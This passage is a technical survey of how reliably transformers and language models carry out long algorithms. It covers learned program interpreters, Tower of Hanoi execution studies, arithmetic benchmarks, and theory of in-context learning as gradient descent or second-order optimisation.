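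Testing single steps is therefore not enough to establish that long programs will work. A network that got one step in 1,200 wrong would have about a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,700 steps, yet it would fail on most programs of 1,000 steps. The MicroPy test is much larger, with 225,000 steps. If those steps were independent samples, a perfect score would make an error rate above about 1 in 75,000 unlikely. But at that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would succeed only about a quarter of the time. The true error rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

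Real errors aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The MicroPy model that had never trained on procedures without inputs could fail whenever a program called one, so a user couldn't predict much about a particular program from the model's average error rate. The answer can also still be correct after an error, for example if the SUBLEQ network corrupts a cell that the program never reads again.

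Both machines do have one advantage over the looped networks in the previous section, whose internal states deteriorated over many passes. Each step ends with a choice of discrete tokens, so small errors inside the network don't build up from step to step unless they change which token is chosen.

### Predicting a program's output without seeing the program

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, also trained networks on random programs from a universal language, but for a different task. The networks saw only a program's output, one symbol at a time. To predict the next symbol, they had to infer what kind of program might be producing the sequence.

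The ideal method for this task is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Suppose only two programs fit the sequence, a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 13-bit program that continues with 1. The first has eight times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. No computer can carry out the full method, because it involves infinitely many programs and some of them never stop.

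Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. The training data came from programs that ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and produced up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and outputs from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on this data also did slightly better on other algorithmic tasks, but they predicted poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks are universal in the way Solomonoff induction is.

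A predictor can also do well on average but very badly on some programs. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) prove that if a predictor's average loss is within η bits of the best possible, its extra error is at most about η when averaged over programs as they occur in training. But for a program with a share w of the training weight, the extra error can be as large as about η/w.

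Suppose that an opening sequence appears once in a million training examples. If a predictor guesses at random for the next 10,000 symbols after that opening, its average loss rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. But on the rare program that produces the opening, all 10,000 predictions are no better than chance. Li and Teng show that giving a neglected group of programs a larger share of the training data improves the guarantee for that group. Their theorem is about predictors, but Xu and colleagues' second sampler applies the same remedy to rare steps.

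### How standard, and how arbitrary?

Both interpreters are ordinary transformers, and gradient descent found all their weights. Under Papailiopoulos's rules for a contest for small transformers that add ten-digit numbers, weights count as trained if the training algorithm would work with any model and dataset, and contestants may choose their own data formats and curricula. Both interpreters meet this criterion, though the SUBLEQ machine also needed a loss function that depended on which positions change.

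Both projects trained on unusual data, in which a working interpreter had supplied the correct result of every step, so the networks learned to imitate a procedure that people had already written. Zaremba and Sutskever, by contrast, trained on only programs and their final outputs. Each of the two systems also relies on an outside loop, described earlier, for some of its bookkeeping.

The programs are "arbitrary" only within tight limits. The SUBLEQ machine accepts any program that fits in its 32 cells, but most useful programs don't fit. MicroPy is much closer to an ordinary programming language, and its test runs are more than 100 times as long. For both, the claim about all programs of the permitted size is inferred from a small sample. Cai and colleagues checked every case in their work, but nobody has done so for these two, and it would be much harder because each step can depend on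 information anywhere in the input.

An interpreter also needs someone to supply the algorithm. For example, a large enough MicroPy interpreter could find the hidden subset in a parity problem if a user gave it a program for Gaussian elimination, with the labelled examples as data. A network trained directly on those examples would have to learn a method from them. An interpreter could run a program that searches for the method, but trying every 40-bit program would mean testing about a trillion of them.

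*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses gradients to make this search more efficient. Its interpreter applies the same small network to each token of a program in turn, and the tokens' meanings are learned in training rather than designed by people.

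## How reliably do current language models carry out long algorithms?

Unlike the interpreters in the previous section, which trained only on program steps, large language models train on a wide range of text, and a user can describe a procedure and ask the model to follow it. A common test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks.

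A model could carry out a known method by writing out every move, write a short program that generates the moves, or devise its own method from the rules. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that the model can do the others, and a dispute in 2025 was largely about the difference between them.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three other puzzles:

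- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row change places
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there
- Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks

Adding pieces makes each puzzle longer without changing its rules. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

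On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but the models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves). Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models' traces got shorter, even though most of the token budget was unused.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them, because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one. But the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle, so the models could probably already produce its algorithm. If they were failing to carry it out, supplying it again would not help.

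The main reply, Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days and pointed out that a move takes about ten tokens, so a budget of 64,000 has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. The token limit can't explain the collapse, which Lawsen concedes came before nine disks for most models. Lawsen instead argues that models cut long answers short, and one model's output included a note that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some failures but not all, because the simulator also detected early mistakes, such as a wrong move by Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the first 50 moves of the 12-disk puzzle.

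Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test wrongly counted these cases as failures. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. The models did very well in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that they could produce the algorithm as code. It doesn't show that they could write out 32,767 correct moves. It also doesn't show that they could have devised the method, since programs for this puzzle are easy to find online.

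### Following a plan step by step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that tests only execution, so the model doesn't have to plan or recall any facts. The prompt gives a list of words with a number for each, such as apple = 12, river = 7 and chair = −30. The user then names words one at a time, and the model has to keep a running total of their numbers. For apple, river and chair, the right answers are 12, 19 and −11.

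Without a reasoning trace, most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. They marked a new answer as correct if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

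The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. One likely cause is that training on text rewards plausible continuations, and another mistake is plausible after a series of mistakes.

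Qwen3 models that wrote a trace before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right, or because the system removed old traces, so that each turn started afresh. Removing the history also helped models that wrote no trace.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the error rate this would imply if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

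| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These figures date from 2025, and newer models have replaced all four. The task is also easier than one would expect from its length, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, each move depends on the position left by the previous moves.

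### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked this small model, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and ordinary code put these into the next prompt. The input therefore stayed short however long the run became, as it did for the MicroPy interpreter.

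For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. A million-move run would then fail about once in a thousand attempts, whereas without voting it would almost certainly fail.

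This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that they mostly were, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. They also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding the badly formatted and overlong replies reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

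The result shows that a fairly weak model can take part in a very long computation if someone else supplies the algorithm, the division into steps, the memory and the error correction. It doesn't show that the model could keep track of a million moves in its own trace. Voting on each step also matters, since a majority vote over whole answers helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it.

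Voting can lower accuracy if a step is hard enough. If the model gets a move right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning the vote. *LEAD* (2026), which tested the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with the strategy supplied, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps. It also found that reliable execution required splitting up the task, but that the system couldn't recover from a mistake when each step ran in complete isolation.

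### Results from 2026

Language models have become much better at arithmetic. But when *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers and write only the answer, most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy fell further as the numbers approached 100 digits.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten newer models on 31 October 2026 with 220 sums and products, allowing up to 32,768 tokens for the trace and answer together. The table shows five of the models.

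| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 20-digit numbers | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 | 217/220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60/60 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 20/20 | 216/220 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60/60 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 20/20 | 207/220 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59/60 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 20/20 | 199/220 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50/60 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 3/20 | 149/220 |

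The top four models can carry out a fairly long calculation accurately, since multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products. *AI-rithmetic* asked models for no working, so its scores can't be compared directly with the scores here. The samples are also small, so a model that fails on one problem in ten would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

Most of Gemini's remaining errors came from running out of tokens, which a user can easily notice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within their token budgets, and their wrong sums looked just like their correct ones.

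Mohsenvand's own system got all 220 problems right using a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with extra training on single steps of arithmetic. In each forward pass, the model reads three cells of a worksheet and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, while ordinary code moves around the sheet. Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 possible inputs to a step. A computer-checked proof shows that this check guarantees correct answers to problems of any length, provided the surrounding code is correct. Cai and colleagues used the same kind of argument for recursive programs. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee in general if each step can read all the earlier ones, as in an ordinary trace.

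Language models do worse on unfamiliar algorithms than on addition, which is very familiar. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked four models to run 116 random Turing machines for 8 to 128 steps. The prompt explained how to perform a step, and the run ended at the first mistake. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct after 60 steps. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps.

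The two newest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because of the settings. Lima and colleagues left reasoning at its default level, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists that model's default as "none". The results may therefore understate what the models can do.

The models also did better when they could see the whole history of the run than when they saw only the current tape. This doesn't necessarily conflict with self-conditioning, because every run stopped at its first error, so the history contained only correct steps. Lima and colleagues suggest that these steps served as worked examples.

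In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models explicit lists of arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. In traces that showed the working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Many replies skipped steps or gave no answer. Some procedures also divided by zero or produced infinite values, and the researchers deliberately kept these cases, so length wasn't the only difficulty.

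*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of ordinary software without running it. The best setting got 93% right on short runs and 77% on long ones. In one example, the short run went through a loop 5 times and the long run 1,002 times. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. Even the best setting scored below 66% when the model had to report the program's internal values. Models may therefore have reached some correct outputs through a shortcut, although reporting several values is also harder than giving one output.

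### Using tools and devising algorithms

A model that can run code doesn't need to execute a long algorithm itself. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell on longer sums when it answered directly, but not when it could run code. But the model can still write the wrong program or give it the wrong numbers. Mohsenvand trained a version of the small model to call the worksheet from a conversation. For about 7% of new word problems, the model set up the wrong calculation, which the worksheet would then carry out exactly.

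Tools can also do the calculations while the model keeps a long procedure in order. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used MD5, a standard procedure that turns a piece of data into a short fingerprint. gpt-oss-120b completed it through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. The tools did all the arithmetic, while the model chose each call and copied four numbers from one to the next. The same model got none of Mohsenvand's 300-digit sums right, mostly because it ran out of tokens.

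Testing whether a model can devise an algorithm is harder, because a familiar algorithm may come from its training data. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) addresses this by first making a model unlearn the algorithm. In one example, the researchers removed Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast way to find shortest paths, from a model with 4 billion weights. The model then tried a slower known method, which exceeded the time limit. Without feedback from a verifier, models' later attempts tended to become shorter and more generic. An example from such a small model is weak evidence about what the largest models can invent.

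### What these tests say about standard training

Developers disclose so little that it's hard to trace any of these abilities to standard training. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* lists GPT-5.2's number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. We don't know how many worked sums such a model has seen, or how long they were, so a correct 1,000-digit sum may not be an example of length generalisation. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and so goes beyond reducing prediction error on text.

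A current language model's architecture may also differ from that of a standard transformer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose design is public, only 6 of the 24 layers use full attention. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running memory instead.

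## Can transformers learn a learning algorithm that runs in context?

Standard training can teach a transformer to run a learning algorithm on the examples in its input, at least for simple families of problems. Researchers usually study this by training small transformers from scratch on artificial problems for which statisticians know the best method.

### A new function in every prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment that much of the later work copies. For each prompt, the training program draws a new random function from a fixed family. In the simplest family, the function is f(x) = w · x, where x is a list of 20 numbers and w is a list of 20 hidden weights. The network reads x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and has to predict the function's value at each new input. Because w changes with every prompt, the network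 can't store it during training and has to estimate it from the earlier examples in the prompt.

The network was a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, trained by gradient descent from a random start on 32 million prompts. Training was helped most by a curriculum that began with inputs containing only five non-zero numbers. The curriculum mostly saved time for 20-number inputs, but it was essential for 50-number inputs, because without it the loss hardly fell in 500,000 steps.

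The standard method for this problem is least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the total squared error on the examples. With 20 examples and no noise, it recovers w exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Memorisation can't explain the network's accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different weight vectors did almost as well as the original, although the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5.

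The network was also accurate on some kinds of unfamiliar prompt. When every example lay in one region of the input space and the new input lay in another, its error after 40 examples was only 0.004. But when Garg and colleagues made all the inputs three times as large, the error rose to 0.58, while least squares still made no error. So the network had learned something close to least squares for inputs of roughly the size it trained on, but not for much larger ones.

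They also trained separate transformers on three harder families, with these results on new functions from the same family:

| Family of functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of the 20 weights non-zero | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso: 0.08 |
| Decision trees with four levels of questions | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost: 0.62; greedy tree building: 0.80 |
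| Neural networks with 100 hidden neurons | 100 | 0.17 | A network of the same design trained on the examples: 0.17 |

Lasso is a version of least squares that favours weights of zero, and XGBoost is a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. The transformer's large lead on trees is partly due to its earlier training on trees of exactly this kind, whereas XGBoost had only the 100 examples. The trees depend only on whether each input is positive or negative, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received just the signs. The transformer was still much better, and Garg and colleagues suggest that studying how such a network works might reveal new algorithms.

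These results are all observations of behaviour. They show that the networks learn from examples, but not which algorithm they use.

### One layer as one step of gradient descent

One algorithm a transformer might learn to run in context is gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple construction in which one layer of linear attention performs one step of gradient descent. Linear attention leaves out the softmax function and weights each value by the raw dot product of query and key.

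Suppose each token holds one example, an input xᵢ together with its value yᵢ. Choose the weights so that the key is xᵢ, the value is yᵢ and the query is the new input x_query. If the layer also multiplies its result by a constant η/N, where N is the number of examples, it returns

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

Now take a linear model w · x and train it on the same examples by gradient descent. Its error and gradient are

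L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If w starts at zero, the gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The model's prediction for the new input is w · x_query, which equals the attention layer's output. The layer computes this prediction directly from the examples, without computing w explicitly.

For instance, let x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = −1. The new input is (1, 1) and η = 1. The dot products of x₁ and x₂ with the new input are both 1, so the layer returns ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

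A second layer can take a second step because the first layer changes the examples as well as the prediction. It subtracts the current prediction for each example from that example's yᵢ, so 2 and −1 become 1 and −0.5. The next layer applies the same formula to these remaining errors and gets ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, bringing the total to 0.75.

| Steps | Implied weights | Remaining errors on the examples | Prediction for (1, 1) |
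|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.75) | 0.5 and −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Least squares | (2, −1) | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Each further layer halves the remaining error. A step size of 2 would reach the right answer in one step, but only because these two inputs are perpendicular and equally long. For most prompts, no single step size would do that.

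The same layer can learn curves if a feed-forward network transforms the inputs first. For example, if the network turns x into x², the layer can learn the function 3x² because it is linear in x².

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) independently gave more elaborate constructions that use softmax attention and feed-forward networks. One performs a step of gradient descent on a single example. Another updates the exact solution to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) one example at a time. Several of these constructions solve the same problem, so they can't show which method training will find.

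### Which algorithm does training find?

Training a single layer of linear attention produces the construction almost exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with 10 examples of 10 numbers each. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions were nearly the same as those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, its weights also matched the handmade ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss as either.

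The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse together when the inputs were larger than in training. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row, with each update reduced to 75% of its size, the error kept falling just as it did for gradient descent. This evidence is unusually strong because it compares the weights as well as the answers. Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers, a term for trained models that themselves run an optimisation process.

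The match is weaker for deeper networks. Networks with two to five layers of linear attention did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. They behaved more like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which, before each step, shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. But the researchers had to tune two numbers per layer to match a five-layer network, and averaging the trained and handmade weights no longer worked without further corrections. Networks with softmax attention and layer normalisation also resembled the construction, but less closely.

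The format of the prompt also matters. The construction needs each input and its value in the same token, whereas language-like prompts put them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, its performance matched one step of gradient descent, not two, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each value into the same token as its input.

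Akyürek and colleagues studied standard transformers with up to 16 layers, on inputs of eight numbers. The best network's predictions were very close to those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the convention in least squares is to use the smallest. The network's predictions were close to those of the smallest vector too.

With noisy examples, the best method is ridge regression, which estimates the weights as

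w = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs, y lists their values, and I is the identity matrix. The noise has variance σ² and the hidden weights have variance τ². If the only example is x = 1 with y = 2, and the two variances are equal, the estimate is 2/(1 + 1) = 1, because half of the observed value is probably noise. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels, and each network behaved most like ridge regression with the best penalty for its noise level.

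The size of the network affected which method it resembled. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

These comparisons use only final predictions, so they can't distinguish between the many procedures that end at the least-squares answer, such as solving the equations directly or running gradient descent for long enough. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the network's internal values. The probes recovered Xᵀy, an intermediate quantity in both of their constructions, from about layer 7 and the final weights from about layer 12, an order that fits either algorithm. But the probes worked well only when they could apply a non-linear function, whereas the constructions store both quantities in a directly readable form.

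### Faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared how quickly different methods approach the answer. They trained 12-layer transformers as Garg and colleagues did, froze the weights, and fitted a separate output step to each layer so that they could compare the prediction after each layer with the successive steps of known algorithms.

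The best match was a form of Newton's method, which solves least squares by gradually improving an estimate of a matrix inverse. If S = XᵀX and M is the current estimate of its inverse, the next estimate is

2M − MSM.

With ordinary numbers, the rule replaces m with 2m − sm² and approaches 1/s. Each round squares the relative error, 1 − sm, so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.0625, then 0.004, then 0.000015. A method that halves the error at each step, as gradient descent did in the two-example problem, needs 15 steps to reach the error that Newton's method reaches in four.

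Each layer in the middle of the network made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match one layer's progress grew exponentially with depth, reaching hundreds for some layers.

Fu and colleagues also tested inputs that varied 100 times as much in half the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent is slow on such data because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones. It took about 2,000 steps. The 12-layer transformer did as well as 21 rounds of Newton's method, which a network taking one gradient step per layer could not have done.

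This is strong evidence that these networks don't run ordinary gradient descent, but it isn't strong evidence for Newton's method in particular, because another fast method, BFGS, showed a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues claim only that the networks approximate some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They also constructed a transformer that performs k rounds of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. This proves that a transformer can run such a method, but it doesn't explain how the trained networks work, because the constructed transformer uses a different kind of attention and performs only one round per layer.

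The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is also smaller than it seems, because GD++ corrects for curvature too, and Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method. Researchers separately dispute whether large language models do anything similar.

### Proofs about training

The experiments can't explain why training finds these methods. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights give the lowest possible loss for one layer of linear attention on random linear functions. They proved that the best layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix A before taking the step:

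w ← w − A∇L(w).

The matrix A lets the step size differ between directions. Suppose x₁ = (10, 0) with y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = −1, so the right weights are (0.2, −1). The gradient at zero is (−10, 0.5). An ordinary step of size 0.02 gives (0.2, −0.01). The first weight is then correct, but the second has moved only 1% of the way to its correct value. After 100 such steps, the second weight is 63% of the way there. If A instead multiplies the first entry of the gradient by 0.02 and the second by 2, one step gives (0.2, −1).

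This matrix is the inverse of the covariance of the two inputs, which measures how much they vary in each direction. A trained layer can't compute a new A for each prompt, because A is part of its weights. For prompts with many examples, the best fixed A is close to the inverse of the average covariance across the training data. With fewer examples, the best step is smaller, because a short prompt provides less reliable information. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, the best step size is n/(n + d + 1) for n examples.

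For 40 examples with inputs of 20 numbers, that is 40/61, or about 0.66. The remaining average error is 21/61, or about 0.34, on the same scale Garg and colleagues use. Their 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006, so it must be doing far more than one step.

Ahn and colleagues proved which weights are best but not that training reaches them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does for one layer trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that the loss is flat, or arbitrarily close to flat, at certain weights that perform several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, so training might settle elsewhere. In their experiments with three-layer networks, training did approach these weights, and the loss fell almost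 to zero.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, extended the theory to several steps by repeating one layer of linear attention L times. They proved that the best weights perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and that gradient flow gets close to those weights when the inputs vary equally in all directions. They fixed most entries of the weight matrices at values that suit the algorithm, so training only had to find the matrix A.

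The theorem about the best weights also assumes that 8Ld²/√n is at most 1/4ᴸ. For inputs of 10 numbers and two loops, each prompt would need more than 650 million examples. In experiments, though, training succeeded even when the prompts contained fewer examples than there were numbers in each input. Networks trained with two or five loops also kept improving when they ran for more loops at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. This suggests that they had learned a step that works repeatedly, rather than a calculation that is accurate only after two or five loops.

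Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, pointed out that the error Gatmiry and colleagues could guarantee was no better than one gradient step achieves, and proved with a more careful analysis that looping does help, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) similarly shows that a looped transformer can carry out many gradient steps without an enormous prompt, provided the examples don't vary much more in some directions than in others. That result doesn't show that training finds such a transformer.

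Huang and colleagues also studied a one-layer network that writes a trace. Its task is to output the hidden weights, and it is trained on traces that list the weights after each step of gradient descent. For the first two-example problem above, the trace would be (0, 0), (1, −0.5), (1.5, −0.75) and so on. Without a trace, the best such network takes only one step of gradient descent. They proved that a network trained on traces by gradient flow learns to take many steps, and that about log d steps make the error very small.

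The proof covers the network's own traces as well as the correct ones it trained on, so it rules out a build-up of errors. It also holds when the network runs for more steps at test time than in training, and when the covariance of the inputs differs moderately from training. But the proof assumes step supervision, starting weights of zero wherever the algorithm doesn't need them, and a loss averaged over infinitely many prompts.

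### Classification and softmax attention

Most of these proofs leave out softmax, which nearly all real transformers use and which changes the calculation. In the first two-example problem, linear attention predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0), and doubling the input to (2, 0) doubles the prediction to 2. With the same queries, keys and values, softmax attention's prediction rises only from 1.19 to 1.64. Softmax attention returns a weighted average of the two values, so its prediction can never exceed the larger value, which is 2.

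Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, studied classification, in which the values are categories instead of numbers. In their analysis, softmax transformers can still learn by gradient descent in context, but on a model that uses a kernel instead of working with the inputs directly. A kernel is a measure of similarity that can capture curved boundaries between categories. The step size also depends on the examples in the prompt, while in the linear construction it is fixed. Their experiments support the idea that softmax adapts better to the context, though in the paper's title they say only that transformers "may" learn this way.

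Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, proved a more specific result for two categories by constructing softmax transformers in which each layer performs exactly one step of normalised gradient descent on the examples. These transformers perform logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one category as 1/(1 + exp(−w · x)). Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

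They also proved that training can produce such a network. A single attention layer is trained to output the result of one gradient step, and running the trained layer repeatedly gives the full algorithm. The proof guarantees that training converges and that the looped network works on some data unlike its training data. But this target is again a form of step supervision, so the network doesn't learn gradient descent from the categories alone.

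### From memorising tasks to learning them

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to train a network that could learn a much wider range of tasks in context than linear functions, with as little as possible built in. Some networks learned new tasks from examples, some memorised the training tasks, and some never learned to use the examples. The outcome depended on the number of training tasks, the size of the network and the details of the optimisation.

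An example shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose every task is to sort pictures into ten categories, but each task assigns the labels 0 to 9 to the categories in a different order. There are about 3.6 million such orders. If the training data use only ten of them, the network can memorise all ten and use the examples only to recognise which one applies. It will then fail on an eleventh. If the data use a million orders, memorising them takes much more capacity than a general method, such as finding the most similar example and copying its label.

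Garg and colleagues found that, for linear functions, training on 1,000 different weight vectors was enough for some learning in context, and 10,000 came close to the result with unlimited vectors. When they limited the number of complete prompts instead, the corresponding figures were 100,000 and a million. These thresholds apply to one network and one family of functions, and a broader family would probably need more tasks.

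Kirsch and colleagues also found that how well these learners perform depends less on the number of weights than on how much memory the network can use for its next prediction. This makes sense because the network has to hold everything it learns about a new task in temporary values. They could make general learning more likely by biasing the training data, so in practice the learning algorithm still depends on the experimenter's careful choices.

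*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) applies this approach to more realistic data by training a transformer on several small datasets from different domains. One reason for using small, known datasets is that researchers can check whether the test tasks overlap with the training tasks, which is often impossible for large language models.

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, classifies the rows of a real table, such as patients in a medical study, after training only on synthetic tables. A user supplies a table in which some rows have labels, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. It builds on work by Müller and colleagues, who trained transformers to approximate Bayesian inference and, according to Garg and colleagues, applied them to real tables and images.

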